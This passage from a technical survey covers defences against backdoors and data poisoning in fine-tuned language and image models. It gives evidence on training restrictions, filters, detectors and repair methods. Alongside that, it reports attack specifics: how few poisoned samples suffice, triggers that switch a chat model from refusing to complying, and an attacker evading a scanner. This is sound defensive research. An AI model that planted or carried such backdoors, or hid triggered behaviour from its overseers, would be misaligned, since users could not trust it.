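| 15 epochs | 94.62 / 100.00 | 94.29 / 87.28 |
| 1 epoch | 90.77 / 35.20 | 93.79 / 61.84 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.78 / 100.00 | 94.23 / 86.18 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60 / 60.75 | 91.76 / 42.21 |

No single restriction did best against both attacks. When Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with older defences, they reported the bottleneck's result for the inserted sentence and the learning-rate restriction's result for the biblical style. A user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose a restriction this way.

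More poison also weakened the protection, by an amount that depended on the trigger. With a bottleneck of 1, raising the poisoned share from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the success rate of the nonsense-word attack only from 10.20% to 14.47%. For an attack that rewrites sentences into an unusual grammatical form, raising the poisoned share from 10% to 20% increased the success rate from 42.11% to 65.90%.

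The small firm with 50,000 photographs would benefit less from this approach. On CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained image network, a low learning rate and few epochs gave some protection against a patch trigger but reduced clean accuracy. Neither helped against a blended pattern.

### Stopping early

A year later, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested early stopping on a larger model, a 3-billion-weight version of T5. They trained it on ten datasets of about 500 samples each, half on sentiment and half on toxic language, and added 100 poisoned samples, which were negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" and were labelled positive. They measured how often the model misjudged negative texts with that name in thirteen tasks it had not trained on.

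| Training | Attack success rate | Loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 92.8% | none (baseline) |
| 2 epochs, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 epochs, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Early stopping was better on both counts and took a fifth of the training time, but the user has no signal for when to stop. Validation accuracy was still rising after the second epoch, so a user following ordinary practice would continue training, and most of the backdoor's growth came between the third and sixth epochs. Wan and colleagues point out that a victim unaware of the attack has to guess how much accuracy to give up.

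Larger models were also easier to poison in this test. With 100 poisoned samples, the model with 3 billion weights misclassified inputs more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. A stopping point that works on a small model may therefore come too late on a larger one.

### Whether LoRA makes poisoning harder

LoRA restricts training by design, so it might be expected to offer some of this protection automatically. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, examined this mathematically. Take two inputs to a layer, $x$ and $x'$. Under full fine-tuning, a training step on $x'$ changes the layer's output for $x$ roughly in proportion to $x^{\top}x'$. With LoRA, the proportion is at first

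$$x^{\top}A^{\top}A\,x'$$

where $A$ is the adapter matrix that reads the layer's input. If the input has 1,000 numbers and the rank is 8, $A^{\top}A$ keeps only 8 of the 1,000 possible directions. With the usual starting values, it also shrinks those 8 to about a third of their size. A trigger that lies mostly in the other 992 directions therefore has little influence on that layer when training begins.

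Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, and their experiments support this. They also find that LoRA is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training data to reduce the model's overall performance. LoRA's simplicity makes a trigger harder to learn, but it also makes the model less able to fit the real task when the training data contains bad samples. Raising the rank makes LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks in which only one layer differs between the two methods, so they indicate a tendency but don't give a safe rank.

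That tendency is too weak to rely on. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5, an open language model, to recognise prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions). Lelle added malicious prompts to the 546-sample training set, each starting with a reference to a technical standard and labelled "benign". With 25 of these prompts, the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 95.4% and 96.6% at all three ranks.

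So a lower rank barely hurt performance on this task and halved the attack's success. A user could reasonably try rank 8 first. But a classifier that lets through half of the triggered attacks is still unsafe, and the attacker might restore the attack's success by adding a few more poisoned samples. At rank 16, success rose from 31.1% with 15 poisoned samples to 72.8% with 20 and 93.9% with 24. These figures are averages over three training runs, on a test set with only 60 malicious prompts.

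Five poisoned samples had no effect on the model with 1.5 billion weights, but with the 7-billion-weight version the attack succeeded 58% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low rank protects the model, because a given rank is a smaller fraction of a larger model's width and so should make the trigger harder for that model to learn. A larger model's greater ability to learn can outweigh whatever protection a low rank gives.

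All of this applies to poison in the user's own dataset. If the downloaded model already contains a backdoor, restricting its training can preserve it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) addresses why LoRA training on clean data fails to overwrite a backdoor.

### Why the percentage of poison is misleading

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the dataset. A larger dataset is therefore less protective than the usual measure, the share an attacker controls, suggests. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using more data for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much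 clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

Their fine-tuning tests are closer to a downstream user's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed the request. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed.

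They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. For $p$ poisoned samples among $n$, they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,p}}$$

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and predicted success is close to zero. As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches 100%. For a given success rate, $p$ grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. The constant 0.9 is rounded and gives totals lower than those in the tests, but it doesn't affect this ratio. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas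 could fit the same results, so this one summarizes the tests and isn't a general law.

A likely reason is that clean samples never contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing about it from them. Adding more clean samples reduces the proportion of poisoned data but doesn't counteract its effect.

If 0.1% of a firm's 1,000 training samples are poisoned, that is one sample, which probably does nothing. At the same rate, a firm with 100,000 samples has 100 poisoned ones, more than the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed. Buying another 900,000 clean samples would lower the second firm's share to 0.01% but leave all 100 poisoned samples in place. The firm would pay for ten times as much training and probably gain very little.

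Lowering the learning rate still helps. With 1,000 samples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This is the best evidence that the older approach carries over to larger chat models, but the protection is limited because an attacker who can plant 20 samples can often plant 90. Training for fewer epochs probably also helps, by reducing how often the model sees each poisoned sample, but an attacker could offset that with more samples too.

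The position of poisoned samples in the training order also matters. When they all came at the start, later training on clean data eventually brought the attack's success close to zero. Poisoned samples at the very end also had little effect when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the steps were too small by then. Attacks worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly, which is also the result of shuffling the dataset.

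The number of poisoned samples needed doesn't stay nearly constant for every kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that gives a model a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion. Its effect depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because a general attitude can affect many ordinary answers, which lets clean samples counteract it. Clean samples don't counteract a behaviour tied to a rare trigger in this way.

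### What filtering text can miss

If the number of poisoned samples matters, a filter has to be judged by how many it leaves behind. A filter that removes 90% of 1,000 poisoned samples leaves 100, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Wan and colleagues tried deleting the samples with the highest loss, because their poisoned samples had wrong labels and should therefore have high loss in a partly trained model. After two epochs, discarding 6.3% of the dataset removed half of the 100 poisoned samples. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack's success to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. Early stopping alone had reduced the attack's success further without a second training run, but it lowered accuracy slightly more.

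How well the filter works also depends on when the user measures the loss. Removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 22.4% of the dataset before any fine-tuning, but 53.2% after six epochs, when the model had already learned the poison.

Counting words takes far less computing and needs no graphics card. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 film reviews that were already positive. The small language model they fine-tuned then misclassified 99.23% of negative reviews ending in that phrase. A loss filter is unlikely to catch the altered reviews because their labels are correct, but the words of the phrase appear unusually often in one class. Raghuram and colleagues report that word counts effectively identified such triggers.

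Their other tests suggest how this could fail. The backdoor still worked well when they replaced "seriously" with a synonym such as "earnestly", so poisoned samples that used several synonyms might plant the same backdoor without making any one word stand out.

Such filters work less well against triggers that aren't single words. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a filter called ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, cut the success rate of attacks that used nonsense words to 10.20%. The rate was still 99.89% for attacks that used an inserted sentence and 86.29% for those that used unusual grammar. Some poisoned data has survived every data-level defence tried on it, including all 11 that Draganov and colleagues tested.

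### Keeping a chat model's refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's refusals when nobody has poisoned the data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues made this point in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The model learned to refuse through changes to its weights, which later training can partly undo. When a firm trains a chat model on thousands of helpful answers, every example rewards the model for complying, so nothing in the dataset reinforces refusal.

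The simplest countermeasure is to add some harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data. Training time grows in proportion to the number of examples added, so adding 100 refusals to a dataset of 1,000 samples lengthens training by about a tenth. This method needs no additional memory.

Including refusals in the fine-tuning data can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also hide the effect of poisoned samples. In their Llama tests, Souly and colleagues used datasets with as many refusals as poisoned samples. One model they examined closely was trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request in the test when the trigger was absent, but complied with 96% of them when the trigger was present. A firm that tested the model only without the trigger would have concluded that it was safe.

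Refusal rates can also rise for the wrong reasons, so the next table compares that model with the original and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 samples without poison. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound harmful, so a lower refusal rate is better. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. Each test used 100 questions.

| Model | Harmless XSTest questions refused | ARC-Easy questions correct |
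|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned without poison | 29% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned with poison and refusals | 39% | 75% |

The model trained without poison became more reluctant to answer harmless questions, although the paper's recipe implies that its dataset contained no refusals either. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model refuse more or less often, so users need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones. ARC-Easy scores fell partly because the fine-tuned models often explained an answer when the test required a letter. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added refusals, because the two datasets also differed in other ways.

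Safe LoRA modifies the adapter after training and needs no extra data. It takes the chat model's weights and subtracts those of the base model, which has not had safety training. The difference shows how each layer changed when the developer trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. For each layer, the method compares the adapter's update with this change. If the two differ too much, it projects the update onto the directions of the change, which removes the part that points elsewhere. For example, if safety training moved a layer along the first of two axes and the adapter's update is (3, 4), the projected update is (3, 0).

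This takes a few matrix products per layer and no backward pass, so it needs little computation compared with the training run. The user needs the base model as well as the chat model, which adds a 14 GB download for a model with 7 billion weights. The layers can be processed one at a time, so the two models don't have to fit in graphics memory together.

The drawback is that the projection discards the 4 in the example whether it weakened refusals or was what the firm's task required. The user sets the threshold that decides which layers to project, and a stricter threshold reduces task performance more. The difference between the two models also includes everything else the developer taught the chat model, such as following instructions and formatting answers, so an update could stay within those directions and still weaken refusals.

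A third option restricts the update during training. The user adds a penalty whenever the fine-tuned model's answers drift from those of the original:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities for the next token after text $x$, $\pi_\theta$ gives the fine-tuned model's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A larger $\beta$ keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original.

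With LoRA, the original model is the same model with its adapters switched off, so the user doesn't have to load a second copy. The penalty needs the original's probabilities, and computing them takes one extra forward pass, which adds about 50% to the arithmetic of a LoRA step. If the texts used for the penalty are fixed, the user can compute these probabilities once and store them, although storing them for the whole vocabulary at every token takes a lot of space.

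The choice of texts matters more than how the penalty is calculated. A penalty on the firm's own training samples works directly against learning the task, and those samples may not include any harmful requests. A penalty on harmful requests protects refusals more directly, but only for requests similar to those the user thought to include. It also holds the model to the original's answers, so if the downloaded model already complies with some harmful requests, the penalty will train the fine-tuned model to keep complying.

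## Checking a downloaded model or adapter before use

Restricting fine-tuning can preserve a backdoor that came with the model, so the user has good reason to check the downloaded file before building on it.

One of the two main kinds of check, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that forces unusual outputs. It needs gradients and usually some clean inputs, but no examples of backdoored models. The other kind computes statistics from the weights without running the model. It can take only seconds, but someone first has to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models.

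### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method for classifiers, uses the class-by-class search described earlier to look for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict each class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a planted shortcut to it. The method turns this difference into an anomaly index and flags any model that scores above 2.

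An encoder has no classes to search, so the user could train a classifier on it and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, show how this can fail. They planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one, then built three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number classifier, with an index of 2.18. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs had no class for the digit one. They scored 1.23 and 1.49 and were not flagged. A firm that only needs to protect its own ten classes might accept this, but someone checking an encoder for many users can't know which classes those users will need.

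DECREE searches the encoder directly. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving almost the same features to every picture with the trigger. In one such encoder, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between pictures' features from 0.24 to 0.99, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE starts with a random pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It stamps them on a batch of clean pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

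$$x_i' = (1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot t$$

It then adjusts $m$ and $t$ to solve

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x_p'),\,E(x_q')\big) > 0.99$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The search therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes all the pictures look alike to the encoder. DECREE divides the size of that pattern by the largest possible size of an input and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels, this corresponds to a patch of roughly 100 pixels. A clean encoder usually needs a larger one.

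Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It found 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds on a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, because it runs one search instead of one per class. Neural Cleanse took about 5 minutes on the ten-class classifiers and 16 minutes on the 43-class traffic-sign classifiers, plus the time to train the classifiers. DECREE also worked with pictures from a different dataset, so the user doesn't need the pre-training data. The small firm could run it on its own photographs.

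But these encoders were fairly easy cases. For attacks with a picture as the target, Feng and colleagues included only backdoors that succeeded at least 99% of the time. They acknowledge that DECREE can miss stealthier attacks and triggers spread over the whole picture, which its search for a small patch isn't designed to find. They also tested an attacker who knew how DECREE worked. This attacker's encoder scored 0.14 and passed, though the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues count the fall as evidence of robustness, but a backdoor that passes the scan and works most of the time is still a serious failure for the user.

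Results from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, are also mixed. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds, but it often needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. It also had trouble when several triggers shared a target or the trigger resembled ordinary content.

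Clean models can also respond strongly to a small pattern. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for these "natural backdoors" in 40 image models and 14 language models, all downloaded and normally trained. Finding such a pattern is therefore evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Reading an adapter's weights

Training a detector on example models is impractical for large encoders. Feng and colleagues note that MNTD, an earlier detector of this kind, needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. If each backdoored encoder takes 48 hours to create, as in one attack they cite, the backdoored models alone would take about 11 years on one machine.

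Adapters take far less time to train than full models, so researchers can produce thousands of examples. PADBench, the largest public library of backdoored adapters, contains 13,300 adapters for several language models. Sun and colleagues released it in 2025 with PEFTGuard, a detector that feeds an adapter's weight changes directly into a neural network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the network must process about 4 GiB per adapter to cover the changes to two matrices in each of 32 layers, however small the adapter file is.

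*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) replaces those weight changes with a short statistical summary. It also needs a trained detector, but training it takes much less computing. Z-PEFT works on the attention part of each layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Each layer's attention is divided into 32 heads in this model, and each head uses its own part of the layer's matrices.

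Z-PEFT first takes the adapter's matrices $B$ and $A$ for the query and value projections, the two attention matrices that PADBench adapters change. It multiplies the rows of $B$ that belong to head $h$ by $A$ to get that head's weight change, $\Delta W_h = B_h A$. It then computes the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of $\Delta W_h$, which measure how strongly the change acts along each of its main directions.

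Computing them from the full matrix would be wasteful, because each head's change has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Z-PEFT factors the two small matrices instead:

$$B_h = Q_b R_b, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_a R_a, \qquad \Delta W_h = Q_b\,(R_b R_a^{\top})\,Q_a^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $Q_b$ and $Q_a$ doesn't change the nonzero singular values, so we can compute them from $R_b R_a^{\top}$ alone. For an adapter of rank 8, that matrix is only 8 by 8.

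The next step reduces each head to 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight statistics about all of them. Two of these statistics are

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose one head has singular values 4, 3, 3 and 2, and another has 9, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 12, but the first head has a concentration of 0.33 and a stable rank of 2.4. The second has a concentration of 0.75 and a stable rank of 1.04, because almost all of its change is in one direction.

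Z-PEFT repeats this for the sum of the query and value changes, which gives 49,152 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, then classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

Pitzalis and colleagues expected backdoors to leave a distinctive pattern because a backdoor has to override the model's earlier behaviour and often depends on a few influential samples. But they found that the detector relied on different statistics for different attacks, such as concentration for one and stable rank for another, so there seems to be no universal sign of a backdoor. A detector trained on some attacks may therefore miss others.

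The main test left one attack out of training and then measured how well the detector recognised it. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. WSD, a third detector, uses five statistics from a single layer.

| | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen attack: inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
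| Unseen attack: RIPPLE, rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Unseen attack: unusual grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Unseen attack: rewritten style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Time to train the detector | 30.7 minutes | 24 hours (limit reached) | 1.45 minutes |
| Time to check the test adapters | 13.6 minutes | 1.22 hours | 0.67 minutes |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard, which completed fewer than three passes over its training data before the 24-hour limit. Its examples would have taken 3.3 TiB of memory, so the researchers had to load them from disk repeatedly. When they trained the detectors on one attack at a time, PEFTGuard did better than Z-PEFT on 4 of the 12 pairs of training and test attacks. It is clearer that Z-PEFT needs less computing. Extracting features from 850 training adapters took 26.8 minutes on a machine with 56 processor cores, or about 2 seconds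 each. A user who obtained the trained detector would not need a graphics card or the base model.

Z-PEFT did much worse in two other tests. It scored 0.635 on an unseen attack called Alpaca. It scored 0.263 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, when the detector's own training data included none of them. The second score is far worse than guessing because Z-PEFT usually ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Users should therefore ignore the detector's result for any type of adapter missing from its training data.

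Users also can't work out the threshold for flagging an adapter from the AUROC scores. Pitzalis and colleagues chose the threshold for their accuracy figures using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which no user would know. They didn't test an attacker who adjusts an adapter to imitate the statistics of a clean one.

### Why good test scores may not carry over

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), from the German security centre CISPA, tested backdoor detectors that use no clean samples on more than 30,000 models. Existing methods failed on most pre-trained models. Their designers had reported strong results but had rarely tested them on such models. The researchers improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained. To find the cause, they examined convergence speed (how quickly an optimisation settles), then used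 it in a new detector. This detector did better than the existing ones but still failed on some attacks.

A likely reason for the original failures is that a detector without clean samples has to assume what a normal network looks like. Pre-training can change how a normal network looks, as it did in Pan and colleagues' tests. DECREE uses clean pictures, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

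Detection scores also depend on how researchers plant the test backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied how intensively the attacker trained on the poisoned data. Trigger inversion and trained detectors both did much worse when this training was gentler or more aggressive than usual. An attacker can make that change without knowing which detector the user will run.

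### Scanning a whole language model

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because tokens are discrete. A search can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can only swap one token for another. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers.

BAIT, a scanner that researchers at Purdue University published in 2025, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue that sentence with unusual confidence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for confident continuations. This works only if the target text is fairly fixed.

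*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output its training data. The researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned samples more strongly than clean samples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, because some outputs may repeat poisoned samples, including the trigger.

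It then groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that recur in at least a third of a group's outputs. If "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" both recur, it joins them into "DEPLOYME". The candidate triggers come from the largest group's strings.

The scanner scores each candidate trigger by placing it in front of ordinary prompts and measuring three effects. The tokens of a real trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. A real trigger also tends to make the output more predictable, and the output should differ from what the model writes without the trigger. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates, which the user can test by adding them to prompts.

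A candidate trigger often doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In a backdoored Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

The whole scan uses only forward passes, so anyone with enough memory to run the model can probably scan it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner detected backdoors effectively, with few false alarms, in models from 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some trained with LoRA. It also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to reconstruct, because the code differs each time.

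An independent test casts some doubt on the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The test was more limited than a run of the full scanner, since every sample used the same settings and was only 30 tokens long. Because the trigger was a tone, there was also no fixed string to recover. The test suggests that memorised text is a weak source of clues about such triggers.

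*CSO-LLM* (2026) argues that no earlier trigger-inversion method for language models had been shown to find the trigger the attacker used. The paper recommends excluding words typical of the suspected target class from the search, because they can make a clean model look backdoored. For example, a search for words that push a film-review classifier towards "positive" may return "wonderful".

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

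A scan of the downloaded file can also miss a backdoor that stays dormant until ordinary fine-tuning on clean data activates it. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, reports that attack success on a vision transformer was below 1% before LoRA fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five datasets, even though the attacker had not seen the users' data.

Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the danger. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report attack success of up to 97% after users had trained every weight. Of the seven defences they tried, including DECREE and Neural Cleanse, six either failed to stop the attack reliably or made the model much less useful, and the seventh worked only on CLIP models.

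A user should therefore scan the finished model as well as the download. Running Neural Cleanse on the small firm's ten-class classifier might take another five minutes. The second scan is worth doing, although passing both wouldn't prove that the model is clean.

### What an alarm means

Suppose that 1% of the models on a hub such as Hugging Face are backdoored. A scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner catches 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is really backdoored is

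$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

About five in six alarms are false. A pass is more reliable, because only 5 of the 9,410 models that pass are backdoored, or about one in 1,900. But the risk was only one in 100 before the scan, and the calculation assumes the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors attackers really use.

The share of flagged models that are actually backdoored depends heavily on how common backdoored models are, which nobody knows. If one in 1,000 models were backdoored, only about 2% of flagged models would be. The share depends just as much on the false-alarm rate. DECREE's results imply a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. At that rate, if 1% of encoders were backdoored, about 36% of flagged encoders would be. But the estimate comes from two errors among 111 clean encoders, and the true rate could plausibly be 6%.

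A second scanner could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both scanners would flag 90 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The number of backdoored models missed would rise from 5 to about 10. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related. Two trigger-inversion methods could both flag a clean model with a natural backdoor, so it makes more sense to combine trigger inversion with a check on the weights.

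A false alarm may matter little to a user choosing among several similar encoders, who can discard the flagged one and download another. It matters more when the model has no good substitute, or when a hub has to decide whether to remove someone's work.

### Scanning once for every user

A hub could scan each model when its owner uploads it and publish the result, so thousands of users wouldn't have to repeat the work. It could also do things that are impractical for one user, such as training a detector on thousands of adapters or keeping a collection of clean models for setting thresholds.

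The computing looks manageable, at least for small models. At 20 seconds each, scanning the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied would take about 430 days on one machine, or just over four days on 100 machines. Large language models would take longer. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At a rate of 5%, the hub would flag about 93,000 models even if every one were clean, and people would have to review them. The hub could start with the most downloaded models, where a missed backdoor would do the most harm. A hub or another service could also try to repair the models it flagged.

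Users would then have to trust several things about the hub's result, starting with what the scan covered. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. It offers malware scanning for prominent models on its Foundry platform. A model with no malware can pass such a scan and still have a backdoor in its weights, so labeling it only "scanned" could mislead users.

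They would also have to trust that the hub scanned the same file they downloaded. To let users check this, the hub can publish a cryptographic hash of the scanned file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can then compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two, which takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require a graphics card.

It is harder to verify whether the hub ran the scan honestly and chose a sensible threshold. If the model and the scanner are both public, other organisations can repeat the scan and publish their own results. But a public scanner also lets an attacker test a model privately and upload it only once it passes. If every user relies on the same scan, they are all exposed to whatever it misses. Keeping some checks secret would make it harder for attackers to test their models in advance, but users would have to take more of the result on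 trust.

A passed scan also covers only the version that the hub scanned, not later fine-tuned copies, and it can't rule out a backdoor that the user's own training will activate. The hub would need to scan the fine-tuned model separately, but many firms never upload theirs. Those firms would have to run the second scan themselves or rely on checking individual inputs once the model is in use.

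## Removing a backdoor with small updates to the weights

A user who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor can try to repair it instead of discarding it. The repair has to weaken the model's response to an unknown trigger without damaging its other abilities. In the image tests described earlier, T-Core did this by replacing suspect channels, while FT-SAM and I-BAU ruined classifiers in which only the head could change. For large language models, the repairs that use less compute work by training a LoRA adapter, editing some of the weights, or correcting the model's activations as it runs.

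### Pruning and plain fine-tuning

Fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, is the usual baseline. The defender runs clean samples through the model, removes the neurons that activate least, and then briefly fine-tunes the rest. A neuron that is mostly inactive on clean samples may serve only to detect the trigger.

In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried the pruning step on poisoned language encoders, which attackers had trained to give fixed features to any text with a trigger. In a BERT encoder poisoned by the NeuBA attack, pruning the last layer left the most effective trigger working every time on film reviews. Heavy pruning in all layers still left it working 65.90% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.20% to 88.91%. The backdoor may not use the neurons that respond least to clean text. However, the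 test was harder than the original method's usual setting because the researchers pruned with general text instead of text from the user's task.

Continuing to train on clean text did no better. With an encoder poisoned by another attack, BadPre, it reduced the best trigger's success rate only from 99.34% to 95.49%. The likely reason, as with adding clean samples to a poisoned dataset, is that the clean data never contains the trigger.

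On larger models, the result depends on which clean data is used. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, fine-tuned backdoored adapters on 300 clean maths problems. This did not reduce the average success rate of backdoors that made Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests, which went from 76.77% to 78.38%. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, instead used harmful requests paired with refusals. This cut the success rate of a trigger based on unusual grammar from 77.78% to 24.24%, but a trigger based on Shakespearean style still worked 87.88% of the time.

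Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor but leave the model almost useless. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Plato's Form* that fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate on a film-review classifier from 100% to 9.9%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 95.7% to 58.1%. Guessing between the two classes would score about 50%.

### Making neighbouring layers agree

CROW, published in 2025, fine-tunes a language model on clean samples and penalises abrupt changes in the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) from one layer to the next. The hidden state changes smoothly between layers when the text is clean, but a trigger can make it jump. Because CROW penalises the jumps themselves, it needs no examples of the trigger and no clean copy of the model.

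Write $e$ for the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input tokens, and $h_l(e)$ for the hidden state after layer $l$ of $L$. The inconsistency between neighbouring layers can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(e) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l(e),\,h_{l-1}(e)\big)\Big)$$

CROW then nudges the embeddings in the direction that makes the layers disagree most, and trains the model to stay consistent anyway:

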